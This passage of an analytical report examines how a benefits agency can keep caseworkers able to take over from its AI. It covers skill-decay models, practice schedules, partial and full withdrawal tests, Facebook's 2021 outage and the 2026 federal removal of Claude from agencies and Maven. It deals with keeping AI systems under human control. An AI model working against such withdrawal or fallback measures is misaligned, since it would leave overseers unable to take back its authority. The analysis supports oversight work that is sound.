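dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and they also copy others, whose average delegation is D̄. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects. Delegation reduces people's skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate even more. Required practice weakens this loop by keeping D down.

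Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps and repeated each simulation 50 times. With no required practice, average final capability was 0.594 when K was 0.85 and 0.162 when K was 0.90. They therefore propose a threshold near 0.85, beyond which human capability collapses. They say it should be treated as a hypothesis until long-term studies test it, because it follows from the form of the equations and nobody has observed it.

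They then set K at 0.9 and required people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI. The first two columns of the table give their results. The other two apply those results to the agency, assuming a fully capable caseworker handles seven claims a day without AI. With the AI, each caseworker can handle 12.5 claims a day (2,500 divided by 200), so each day a caseworker spends practicing reduces capacity by 5.5 claims.

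| Required practice | Simulated capability | Claims a day without the AI | Claims a day with the AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 223 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 0.218 | 305 | 2,390 |
| 20% | 0.305 | 427 | 2,280 |
| 30% | 0.418 | 585 | 2,170 |
| 40% | 0.528 | 739 | 2,060 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that 20 percent practice preserves 92 percent more capability than the baseline, but this raises capability only from 0.159 to 0.305. At the agency, caseworkers who had kept 30 percent of their skill could decide 427 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each day, compared with 1,400 if they had kept all of it. Capability passes 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, only at 40 percent practice.

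A related simulation comes closer to a full withdrawal by making the AI unavailable to everyone at random times. Capability is 0.127 if the AI never fails, 0.16 if it fails 5 percent of the time, and 0.346 if it fails 25 percent of the time. Two days a year is 0.8 percent of working days, which by interpolation would raise capability to only about 0.13, even though the model predicts a large benefit from more frequent interruptions.

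Park and colleagues conclude that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable, and they recommend the equivalent of fire drills. Making the AI fail on purpose during ordinary work would be a mistake, because, as Bainbridge warned, operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Practice sessions that everyone recognises as practice avoid this problem.

The first equation also shows which measurements the agency needs. Suppose that people do a fixed share q of the work themselves, so that D = 1 − q. If we ignore the small number ε, learning and forgetting balance when

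H = 1 − (β/α) × (1 − q)/q

The result depends on the ratio of the forgetting rate (β) to the learning rate (α), which is 0.6 in the simulations (β = 0.03, α = 0.05). At that ratio, capability falls almost to zero unless people do at least 37.5 percent of the work. The simulated results at lower shares are better than this, probably in part because the simulated AI can do only about 70 percent of the tasks, so people still get some practice on the rest. The agency's eligibility function would leave people no such practice if the AI decides every claim.

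For a skill that people learn 50 times as fast as they forget it, the ratio is 0.02. A practice share of 10 percent keeps capability at 0.82, and 5 percent keeps it at 0.62. The minimum share is about 2 percent, or five days a year, so the two days of testing would be too few to keep even this durable skill. The same equation can therefore be used to justify a share of 10 percent or more than 40 percent, depending on a ratio that nobody has measured for casework.

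The paper's estimates do not settle the matter. For each field, such as aviation or colonoscopy, Park and colleagues choose the β that reproduces a single observed decline. They acknowledge that this leaves zero degrees of freedom, so a good fit proves nothing. For the students, β is supposed to measure forgetting, but they may simply have learned less. A broader test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption standing in for delegation. The model fits these scores well with only three parameters, but Park and colleagues concede that such data can't establish cause. Using the internet is also very different from handing mathematics to an AI.

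Their warning about recovery also looks too strong. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and they estimate that a person would take about 2,000 time steps to get from no capability to half. Solving their equation with their values gives about 92. The larger figure equals 1/(αε), the time needed to reach full capability, not half, if learning stayed at its very slow initial rate. In the model, someone who delegates everything loses half her capability in 23 steps, so regaining half from nothing takes about four times as long as losing half. That is a good reason to start practising early, but it would not make the loss permanent.

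### Ways to schedule the practice

The agency could give caseworkers AI-free days for practice. *HAIF*, a recent guide for software teams, recommends such "manual days". One day a week is a practice share of 20 percent. If the whole office takes the same day, it ends that day 600 claims behind. If a different fifth of the caseworkers goes without the AI each day, 40 people decide 280 claims without it while the other 160 decide 2,000 with it. The total of 2,280 exceeds the daily intake, so no backlog forms. Staggered days are therefore better for practice, although they can't replace a test.

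Practice requires spare capacity. The agency could in principle spend up to 45 percent of its caseworkers' time on practice and still process 2,000 claims a day. But if a budget officer cuts 40 posts because 160 people with the AI can handle the intake, any practice will create a backlog. An agency that wants to keep time for practice should include it in its staffing plan, or those hours will look like waste.

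Having people decide a random share of cases unaided spreads the practice more evenly. Each morning the system could send one claim in twenty to a caseworker without the AI's recommendation. Because the choice is random, people see the same mix of easy and difficult claims that they'd face in an emergency, and the agency can use their scores to estimate how well the office would do in one. The agency can protect claimants by letting the AI decide the same claim separately and sending any disagreement to a second caseworker before the letter goes out. The drawback is that a caseworker who decides one unaided claim well in a day of assisted work may still be unable to do seven in a row, let alone keep up that pace for weeks.

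*HAIF* leaves the choice to the team. Whenever an AI produces work that people only review, the team must schedule periodic rounds in which people do that kind of task without AI, and mark those tasks "AI-restricted" on its planning board. In an invented example, a developer remarks that she hasn't written a unit test (a small check on a piece of code) from scratch in three months, and the team plans a round of testing by hand. This is easy to adopt because it uses an existing planning meeting. However, the framework has had no field trial, and according to the paper, such checks may be the first thing teams drop under pressure. Automatically assigning a random share of tasks to people is harder to drop quietly.

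The same label also covers tasks that are too consequential for an AI, such as security audits. If the agency used it mainly for serious fraud cases, caseworkers would practise those and forget how to handle the ordinary claims that make up most of the emergency workload. The label should record why each task was given it, and the agency should count only tasks that people would have to take over as practice.

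Practice can also depend on each person's skill. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegation system should occasionally give people tasks that it would otherwise give to an AI. For junior staff, it should track their progress and choose tasks just beyond what they can already do. The AI might provide a template at first, then withdraw it as the person improves. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI will take over the simpler tasks through which beginners used to become experts.

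Srivastava and colleagues identify suitable practice tasks by comparing how well a learner does from a given starting point with and without help. If the difference is small, the situation is either too easy or too hard for the learner to gain much from it. Suppose a new caseworker gets 95 percent of simple claims right alone and 97 percent with the AI. For claims with foreign income, her figures are 60 and 90 percent, and for claims that raise a new legal question, they are 30 and 35 percent. The agency should send her the claims with foreign income. It should also send her a small random share of all claims, because it can't tell from her scores on hand-picked claims how she would cope with the usual mix.

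The agency also has to decide whether everyone should practise. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, going from no practice to 10 percent adds 0.059 to capability, while going from 20 to 30 percent adds 0.113. If returns increase like this, the agency should concentrate practice in fewer people. If half the caseworkers practised 40 percent of the time and the rest not at all, the agency could decide about 480 claims a day without the AI, compared with 427 if everyone practised 20 percent of the time. This gain is modest and depends on an untested model. The agency would also rely on 100 particular people being at work on the day the AI was unavailable, and the other 100 would be poorly placed to notice the AI's mistakes. Having everyone practise a little and a reserve group practise more seems a reasonable compromise.

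The agency could also measure how much practice its caseworkers need. Park and colleagues call for randomised trials that vary how much people use AI, and an employer with 200 caseworkers can run one. It could randomly assign half of them to a practice share of 5 percent and half to 15 percent, then after six months ask everyone to decide the same set of closed claims without the AI. If caseworkers typically differ by about 1.5 claims a day, groups of 100 would detect an average difference of 0.6 claims a day about four times in five. Until such results exist, a share of about 10 percent is a defensible starting point, provided the agency scores the work and raises the share if the scores fall.

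### Skills that are not worth keeping

Delegating one skill can free time for a more valuable one, and few people regret that clerks no longer do long division. An agency that made its staff practise everything would waste much of what it gained from the AI. To address this objection, Park and colleagues extend their model to two skills that compete for the same time. If AI takes over one skill and people spend all the time saved on the other, their average capability rises slightly. But if AI becomes good at both, both decline. They consider calculators safe because arithmetic is a small part of what people do.

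That reply concerns human capability in general. An institution can ask the simpler question of whether its fallback uses the skill. If an older program would schedule payments in an emergency, nobody needs to practise scheduling them by hand, although someone must still know how to run the program. If standard templates would replace the AI's letters, caseworkers needn't practise writing letters. But the agency would rely on people to decide eligibility, because the legal deadline would still apply. If nobody can do a task any more, there is no skill for practice to preserve, and the agency needs training or a different fallback.

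Comparing costs gives a rough limit on how much practice is worthwhile. If a caseworker costs €50,000 a year, 10 percent of the time of 200 caseworkers costs €1 million. They still process seven claims a day while practising, instead of 12.5, so the loss is 44 percent of that, or €440,000. On the figures used for the test interval, a fallback that always fails costs an expected €10 million a year (a fifth of €50 million). The practice therefore pays for itself if it makes the fallback at least 4.4 percentage points more likely to work. If losing the ability to write letters would cost only €500,000 in an emergency, the expected loss is €100,000 a year, so letter-writing practice that costs more than this can't pay for itself.

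The calculation leaves out the skill needed to check the AI while it is running. *HAIF* argues that checking work is usually easier than producing it, as when a developer verifies a sorting program she couldn't have written. This holds for some of the agency's functions, since anyone can read a letter and see whether it is clear, but it holds less well for eligibility, where a reviewer has to notice evidence that the AI overlooked, which is most of the work of deciding the claim. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who stop doing a task may lose the ability to judge it.

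If the AI becomes much better than any caseworker, practice may no longer be enough for caseworkers to check its decisions. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't adequate, it's unclear whose decision to accept when they disagree. *HAIF* proposes automated tests and similar tools for such cases. But caseworkers don't need to be as good as the AI to take over from it. An office where each caseworker decides seven claims a day, with a few more mistakes than the AI would make, is still much better than one that can't decide any.

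## Full and partial withdrawal

The AI keeps running during practice, so only a withdrawal can show what depends on it. Taking away more of its authority at once reveals more faults but delays more claims. The scope of a withdrawal can grow in six steps, from letting the AI advise but not act to removing every AI system the agency uses, including those in its suppliers' products.

### Six steps of scope

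At the mildest step, the AI still drafts every decision, but a caseworker must sign each one before it takes effect. The agency would need 2,000 signatures a day, or ten from each caseworker. It would learn whether enough people have the legal power to sign, whether its software can record a signature, and whether any other program has been acting directly on the AI's drafts. It would learn almost nothing about caseworkers' skill, because a caseworker can sign drafts for claims she couldn't decide herself. Deciding a claim alone takes her about an hour, so if she signs a draft within two minutes, she has hardly checked it.

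The agency could instead remove one permission, such as the AI's right to send instructions to the payment system. Technicians can remove and restore it in seconds. They would find out whether the payment system rejects the AI's instructions and whether some other program relied on the same account. They wouldn't discover a shortage of skilled people, since the AI would still do the rest of the work and a clerk would only have to release the payments.

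Withdrawing a whole function makes people do that work themselves. If the function is eligibility, the agency learns how many claims its caseworkers can decide in a day, how many they get wrong, and which other functions were using the AI's decisions. But the AI still helps the caseworkers in seven other ways, such as sorting applications before they reach the caseworkers and answering calls from claimants who want to know why they are waiting. The caseworkers may therefore decide more claims than they would if the AI were withdrawn entirely.

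An agency can also withdraw the AI from one office or region while the others keep it. Suppose the agency has ten offices with 20 caseworkers each, and each office receives 200 claims a day. An office can decide 250 claims a day with the AI and 140 without it. If one office loses the AI, it can forward its 60 leftover claims to the other nine, which have spare capacity for 450. With four offices lacking the AI, the agency could still decide 2,060 claims a day, more than the 2,000 it receives. With five, the total falls to 1,950 and a backlog begins. Regional withdrawals therefore do little harm to claimants, but they can't show how the agency would cope if no office had spare capacity. To measure one office's fallback fairly, the agency must either stop it from forwarding claims or count the ones it forwards.

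If the agency withdraws the AI's authority over every function in every office at once, no office still using the AI can help another. Managers have to run all the fallbacks together, so they find out whether two fallbacks need the same people and whether the emergency plan depends on the AI. A full withdrawal still does not cover AI to which the agency never delegated anything, such as the speech recognition in its telephone system or the fraud screening at its bank.

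Removing those systems as well is the widest step, and the hardest to carry out. For example, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' cybersecurity centre used a product from Andesite AI that reached Anthropic's Claude model through Amazon's cloud service. A customer usually can't switch off the model inside such a product, but it can stop using the product for a day or require the supplier by contract to show how the product works without the model. Even then, the customer learns only about its own supply chain. When Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in June 2026, every institution that used them had to look for a replacement at the same time, which no institution can rehearse alone.

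### Testing a valve without closing it

Chemical plants face the same choice with their emergency shutdown valves. These valves may stand open for years but must close quickly if a pipe bursts. Closing one fully stops production, so operators often move it only a tenth or a fifth of the way before reopening it. This shows that the valve hasn't stuck and that the device that drives it works, but not that the valve closes completely or holds back the flow once shut. Operators have to close the valve fully to learn that, which they do much less often, usually when the plant is down for other reasons.

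The rule that a fault goes unnoticed for half a test interval on average extends easily to this arrangement. Let c be the fraction of hidden faults that a partial test can reach. If the agency runs partial tests every T₁ years and full tests every T₂ years, its fallback is broken for a fraction of the time equal to about

cλT₁/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2

Suppose partial tests reach 70 percent of faults (c = 0.7), faults arise once in two years (λ = 0.5), and the agency runs partial tests every quarter and full tests every two years. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.15, so the fallback is broken about 19 percent of the time. More than three-quarters of that comes from the 30 percent of faults that only a full test can reach. (The exact value of the second term is nearer 0.14.)

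Running the partial tests every month would lower the total only from 19 to 16 percent and would add sixteen tests every two years. Running the full test every year instead would lower the total to 12 percent and add only one test every two years. An agency that runs many partial tests should therefore first check when it last ran a full one.

The square-root rule for the cheapest interval applies to each group of faults separately:

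T₁ = √(2C₁/(cλpL)) and T₂ = √(2C₂/((1 − c)λpL))

A full test costs the agency €200,000. Suppose a partial test, which withdraws one function for a morning in each of four offices, costs €40,000. With p and L unchanged, the cheapest intervals are about two months for partial tests and six months for full ones. In the table, a full test replaces the partial test due on the same date.

| Schedule | Share of time broken | Cost of tests per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
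|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test every 3 months | 6% | €0.80 million | €0.63 million | €1.43 million |
| Full every 6 months, partial every 2 months | 7% | €0.56 million | €0.67 million | €1.23 million |
| Full every year, partial every 3 months | 12% | €0.32 million | €1.19 million | €1.51 million |
| Full every 2 years, partial every 3 months | 19% | €0.24 million | €1.94 million | €2.18 million |

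Partial tests save the agency about 14 percent compared with full tests alone, but they make the programme more expensive if managers use them as a reason to postpone the full test. If the agency never ran a full test, a fault that partial tests can't detect would appear after six or seven years on average, then go undetected for another five until an emergency exposed it. Those faults alone would cost about €4.3 million a year.

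The least reliable input to the calculation is c. If c is 0.4, the schedule in the last row leaves the fallback broken between a quarter and a third of the time. The agency could estimate c by checking, for each fault it finds, whether a partial test could have found it. But at one fault every two years, collecting ten faults would take twenty years, and a result of seven out of ten would still be compatible with any true value from about 0.35 to 0.93. The practical alternative is to list everything the fallback needs and mark which of the six steps would show that it was missing, although the list will omit any need its writers don't think of.

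### Facebook's untested case

Facebook had practised for large failures before its global backbone, the network that connects its data centres, went down on 4 October 2021. According to Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), the system that manages the backbone's capacity triggered the failure. Engineers often take parts of the backbone offline to repair cables or update equipment, as Communications of the ACM explains, but this time the whole network went down. The outage began shortly before noon in New York, and the company's services did not return until the evening.

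Facebook also ran drills, which it called storms, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to see how everything else performed. But it had never run one that simulated losing the entire backbone.

Losing the whole backbone at once caused a problem that a regional drill would probably have missed. Staff could not log on to their internal tools, and engineers could not get into the data centres to fix the fault. BTW Media attributes the slow recovery to the loss of ordinary remote access, which meant engineers had to travel to the data centres and pass strict physical and system security before they could restore the network. In a regional storm, the rest of the backbone would presumably have kept those tools available.

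The smaller drills did help. Facebook says they gave its engineers the experience to bring services back and manage the rising load, and it reports no further systemwide failures during the restart. This is the company's view of its own drills, but it makes sense, because restarting many regions mostly means restarting one region several times. Nobody had practised the separate task of getting into a building when the network has failed everywhere.

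The benefits agency could have the same weakness. Suppose its emergency plan calls in extra caseworkers from a staff list that the AI's rostering function keeps up to date. The plan works when the agency withdraws only the eligibility function. When it withdraws everything, the duty manager has no list and can't call anyone. A printed copy would fix this at almost no cost, but only once someone has noticed the problem. If a live full withdrawal would do too much harm, the agency can at least ask the recovery team to start the fallback from a room without anything the AI supplies.

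### The US government's removal of Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the president told agencies to stop immediately but allowed six months for those, like the Department of Defense, that used the products at various levels. The withdrawal was unscheduled, and nobody had planned it as a test or set a date for Claude's return. But it removed one supplier's AI from many working offices, including AI inside other companies' products, which is more than most institutions would risk in an exercise.

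Several civilian departments managed the change quickly. The Treasury told FedScoop that roughly 100 of its engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code and had moved to alternatives easily. They switched to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began testing xAI's Grok. The Secret Service had also used Claude to generate code. Its chief information officer, Chris Kraft, said in FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic’s Claude* that the models in its application were "easy to change out" because users could choose from a long list.

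The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, was also built to run on several models. Thousands of staff use it to summarise, draft and translate, and a source who knew the system told FedScoop that the order had vindicated this design. The replacement model may not have been as good, as The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* reports that the department switched from Claude to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was already outdated.

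These cases are encouraging, but they were among the easier ones. A software engineer who loses one coding assistant can open another and read what it writes. Some agencies had also barely begun to depend on Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services had given it to all staff only in December, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, and the Office of Personnel Management was still trying it out. Most reports of an easy move also come from the departments themselves, and none measures how much work got done before and after.

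The order exposed how little some agencies had recorded about their use of AI. FedScoop found that about half of the 20 agency AI inventories it reviewed for 2025 mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude at all, despite the 100 engineers. The Department of Health and Human Services switched off its staff's access and then told its divisions' information officers to work out what else depended on Anthropic. Listing those dependencies beforehand would have been better, but the removal at least made the officers list them.

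### Maven and the late removal

The military had much more to undo. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. According to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's coding tool, so it would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that on 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start the transition. The US had been at war with Iran since the day after the order and was using Claude in its operations there.

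A new model also needed approval. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), the head of a government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. A fallback that still needs a year of certification isn't available in an emergency, even if it works in the laboratory.

The original six-month deadline was 27 August, but two later memos moved it to 2 September and then to 29 September (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to a memo seen by CBS News, exemptions were possible only for mission-critical work for which "no viable alternative exists", and each request had to include a plan for reducing the risk. This rule is better than a list of exemptions drawn up in advance, because every request identifies a function without a fallback. The benefits agency could adopt the same rule and treat each request as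 a finding.

Accounts of when Claude left Maven conflict. On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved off Anthropic and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

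Both sides may be partly right, since Palantir could have installed other models in Maven months earlier while some analysts went on using Claude. Later statements also leave some doubt. In mid-October, Palantir's technology chief claimed that the replacement was complete and had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but his company had an obvious interest in saying so. When an interviewer asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer than a plain no: "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). The benefits agency can avoid such arguments by counting a withdrawal as begun only when the logs show no requests reaching the AI.

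If the BBC's sources are right, removing one model from one important system took at least seven months, even though the defence secretary demanded it and the supplier's competitors were eager to help. Some of the delay came from reluctance rather than difficulty. In March, Military Times described users who were stalling and others who were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. They had some reason to expect this, since on 26 March a judge temporarily blocked the president's order, and the government's procurement agency put Claude back on its platform. The Pentagon continued the removal under a separate legal designation, which an appeals court upheld in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that contractors whose own tools run on Anthropic's models remain exposed to disruption.

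Almost everyone who lost Claude received another AI model, so the removal tested whether agencies could change supplier and is very weak evidence about whether they could work without AI. The main exception is a small one. An official told Military Times that staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel, and called the shift wasteful. Overall reliance on AI may have grown during the changeover. At the September conference, one official told Vincent that staff could not bring in a product unless they had run it through AI at least once.

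Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model and should have several. That would have made removing Claude much easier. But an institution that can always switch to another model may never find out what its people can do without one. The cost of switching is also uncertain, and in October the Congressional Research Service still listed it among the questions Congress might ask.

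### Choosing what takes over

Competitors' models were a sensible replacement for Claude because the order concerned only one company. They would be useless to a benefits agency if a court ruled that no AI may decide claims. No single fallback suits every reason the agency might have to withdraw its AI, so it has to match its fallbacks to those reasons. The figures for claims in the table are again invented.

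| Fallback for eligibility decisions | Claims decided per day | After a faulty update | If the supplier cuts off access | If a court bars AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's model | Up to 2,500 | Works | Works | Fails |
| Older model from the same supplier | Up to 2,500, with more errors | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Rules-based program and caseworkers | 1,920 | Works | Works | Probably works |
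| Caseworkers alone | 1,400 | Works | Works | Works |
| Orderly stop | 0 | Works | Works | Works |

An older model is most useful after a bad update, provided the supplier still offers it. It needs testing, because instructions written for the new model may not suit the old one. Kraft stressed that an organisation must be able to test a model and trust its output before relying on it. The agency can test the older model on closed claims. If it gets three more claims in a hundred wrong, it will produce 60 more wrong decisions a day, and the agency can decide in advance whether that is better than a backlog. If the agency can run a copy of the model on its own computers, it will also keep the model when the supplier withdraws.

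Simpler software can be more useful than its limited ability suggests. Suppose an old rules-based program can decide the easiest 40 percent of claims, or 800 a day. That leaves 1,200 for the caseworkers, who can decide 1,400 claims of average difficulty a day. The remaining claims are harder than average, and if each takes 25 percent longer, the caseworkers can decide only 1,120. The backlog then grows by 80 claims a day, compared with 600 without the program, and after ten working days it stands at 800 rather than 6,000.

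A reduced service changes what the agency promises instead of who does the work. The agency could make a provisional payment of €500 to each of the 600 claimants whose cases it can't decide that day. If one in ten doesn't qualify and the agency never recovers the money, this costs €30,000 a day. For payment scheduling, the agency could pay existing claimants what they received last month and correct the errors later. Either plan needs legal authority, which the agency should obtain in advance.

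These alternatives help with an objection to withdrawal, which is that people can't take over from an AI whose work no person could do. The objection is often correct about people. The BBC's sources described Claude as critical for sorting vast quantities of information, and an analyst with a spreadsheet won't keep up. At the benefits agency, the fraud function compares every new application with millions of old ones. If 20 of each day's 2,000 claims are fraudulent and caseworkers thoroughly check 40 chosen at random, they will find one fraudulent claim every two or three days.

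But the fallback only has to keep the damage tolerable until the AI returns or something better replaces it. Suppose the AI stops all 20 fraudulent claims each day, worth €3,000 each, and an old program that looks for repeated bank account numbers would stop eight. Using the old program then costs the agency €36,000 a day, which it could bear for weeks. For a one-day withdrawal, the agency could do even better by skipping fraud checks that day and letting the AI examine the claims the next morning, before any money goes out.

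An orderly stop like this is the most neglected fallback, perhaps because it looks like giving up. Operators at a chemical plant who can't run a distillation column without AI may still be able to shut the column down safely. They then have to practise the shutdown, which is shorter and easier to teach than running the column by hand. Someone still has to finish or cancel what the AI has begun, tell the people who are waiting, and keep the records needed to start again. At the agency, staff could do this for appeal summaries in an hour, but payments can't stop.

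The objection is strongest where people can't do the work, simpler software can't do it well enough, and the service can't stop. Some military systems probably meet all three conditions. CBS News reported that the Pentagon's instructions on removing Anthropic's products covered systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare. If AI does something indispensable in such a system, the only acceptable fallback may be another AI that is already approved, installed and tested. An institution without such a replacement can't take back the AI's authority in practice, even if its contract gives it the right to, and it should know this before it delegates the function.

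Having several fallbacks makes it easier to misjudge the scope of a test. If the agency withdraws its AI and a second model takes over within minutes, the test can go perfectly without any caseworker deciding a claim. The agency would then be in the same position as the Treasury after its engineers moved to Codex. The agency should therefore specify which fallbacks are also off in each test. One full withdrawal might let the second model take over, and the next might exclude every AI model and leave the work to the rules-based program and the caseworkers.

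## Rotating which functions are withdrawn

An agency that withdraws one function at a time has to choose which to withdraw next. The easiest choice is the one it withdrew last time, because the instructions already exist and managers can compare the results. At the benefits agency, that would probably be eligibility. After a few rounds, every office would have a printed guide to deciding claims by hand and a list of the caseworkers who do it best, but nobody would have prepared anything similar for payments or rostering.

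Testing eligibility more often wouldn't help. Suppose hidden faults still arise once every two years and are equally likely to affect any of the eight functions. After five years, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of the seven untested fallbacks is broken, however well the eligibility tests have gone.

Withdrawing the same function each time has the advantage of showing whether the office is improving. A function withdrawn only every two years gives too few results to show this. If the agency rotates functions, it can still track some trends by taking the same few measurements at every withdrawal, such as how long it takes to reach the people on the emergency list and how many unfinished tasks the AI leaves behind.

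### Four ways to choose the next function

Suppose the agency withdraws one function each quarter. A fixed order covers all eight in two years, but everyone knows which comes next. This helps somewhat, since each team will check its fallback before its turn. But if each team repairs its fallback just before the test and neglects it afterwards, the agency will pass every test while most of its fallbacks are out of order.

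The agency could instead put eight names in a hat, draw one each quarter and put it back. Nobody can then guess the next function with more than a one in eight chance of being right, but coverage is poor. When k functions are still untested, the chance of drawing one of them is k/8, so the next new function takes 8/k draws on average. The average number of draws needed to cover all eight is therefore

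8/8 + 8/7 + 8/6 + … + 8/1 ≈ 21.7

If one of eight functions is drawn at random each quarter, with repeats allowed, it takes an average of about 22 quarters, or almost five and a half years, to test all eight. After two years, or eight draws, each function has a (7/8)⁸, or 34 percent, chance of never having been drawn, so on average almost three are still untested. The chance that eight draws cover all eight functions is about one in 400.

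If the names drawn stay out of the hat until it is empty, the result is a shuffled list. It covers every function in two years, but the last items are easy to guess. Someone who has kept track of the earlier tests has a one in eight chance of guessing the first function and an even chance of guessing the seventh, and can be certain of the eighth. The average over the whole list is 34 percent (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). The team drawn first also knows that it won't be tested again for the next seven quarters.

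Occasional repeats reduce this problem. Each quarter, the agency could have a one in five chance of ignoring the list and drawing from all eight functions. The list would then take two and a half years to finish on average. The last function on it would come up next with a probability of about 83 percent, instead of with certainty. A team that had just had its turn would face a 16 percent chance of another test within seven quarters, instead of none. That is a fairly weak deterrent, so an agency that suspects teams of neglecting their fallbacks should repeat functions more often.

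The agency can also weight the draw towards riskier functions. Under the square-root formula, a function with nine times the risk should get three times as many tests, provided the tests cost the same. Suppose eligibility and payments are each nine times as risky as any of the other six functions. Each should then have a 25 percent chance in every draw, and the others about 8 percent each. If the agency made the chances proportional to the risk itself, the other six would get only about 4 percent each.

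Even with the right weights, random selection leaves a 10 percent probability that eligibility goes two years without a test, and a 50 percent probability for each minor function.

| Rule | Time to test every function | Chance of guessing the next function | Average time a fault goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 2 years | 100% | 1.0 year |
| Random draw | 5.4 years on average | 12.5% | 1.9 years |
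| Shuffled list | 2 years | 34% on average | 1.2 years |
| Draw weighted by risk | 7.4 years on average | 25% | 0.9 years for eligibility and payments, 2.9 years for the rest |

Regular tests do better in the last column because a new fault is more likely to appear during a long gap between tests than during a short one. The shuffled list does slightly worse than the fixed order because a function that comes first in one round and last in the next goes 15 quarters between tests.

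The agency can combine the weights with the list by shuffling twelve cards, three each for eligibility and payments and one for each of the other functions, and turning over one card a quarter. Every function is then tested within three years, and eligibility and payments are tested once a year on average. Those two teams can't relax after a test if they still have cards in the pack. This method seems the best of the simple rules for an agency whose functions differ widely in risk. Somebody outside the teams should shuffle the cards, because a manager who tries to pick at random may still pass over the function that worries her.

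If a function fails a test, as payments might in March, the agency should test it again as soon as it has repaired the fallback, without waiting for that function's next card.

### Functions that fail together

Some faults appear only when two functions are withdrawn at the same time. Suppose the AI answers 1,680 calls a day, and each would take a person ten minutes. If the agency withdraws the AI only from call answering, 40 of its 200 caseworkers can take the calls while the other 160 use the AI to decide 2,000 claims, as many as arrive each day. If it withdraws the AI only from eligibility decisions, all 200 caseworkers decide their usual 1,400 claims, and the agency falls behind by 600 a day. If it withdraws the AI from both, 40 caseworkers answer calls and the other 160 decide 1,120 claims. The agency then falls behind by 880 a day, and the people waiting for those claims will soon start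 calling too.

A fallback may also depend on the AI's work in another function. The fraud team can manage without the AI's fraud flags as long as it has the sorting labels, but if the agency withdraws both functions together, the team has nothing to work from.

Eight functions make 28 combinations of two (8 × 7 ÷ 2), so testing one combination a quarter would take seven years. The agency can instead group the functions into four fixed pairs and withdraw two pairs each quarter. Four pairs can be combined in six ways, so six withdrawals cover all 28 combinations in a year and a half.

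| Withdrawal | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eligibility and calls | Payments and fraud |
| 2 | Sorting and letters | Appeals and rostering |
| 3 | Eligibility and calls | Sorting and letters |
| 4 | Payments and fraud | Appeals and rostering |
| 5 | Eligibility and calls | Appeals and rostering |
| 6 | Payments and fraud | Sorting and letters |

The two functions in each pair are withdrawn together three times, which accounts for four of the 28 possible two-function combinations. The other 24 each occur once. Covering all 28 takes at least six withdrawals when four functions are withdrawn at a time. Each function must be withdrawn alongside seven others, three at a time, so it must be withdrawn at least three times. For eight functions, that makes 24 places, which fill six withdrawals of four. In the order shown, the first two withdrawals cover all eight functions, so each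 is first tested within six months.

A full withdrawal covers all 28 combinations in a day, but it may be hard to tell which functions caused a problem. It also misses faults that occur only while the AI keeps part of the work. Suppose the AI's sorting function holds back incomplete applications until its eligibility function has asked for the missing documents. If the agency withdraws only eligibility, these applications sit in a queue that no caseworker opens. In a full withdrawal, people sort the post themselves and see every application, so the problem never appears. The six withdrawals include cases where one function is withdrawn and the other stays with the AI, except between the two functions of a fixed pair, which are always withdrawn together. The agency should therefore form new pairs for the next six withdrawals.

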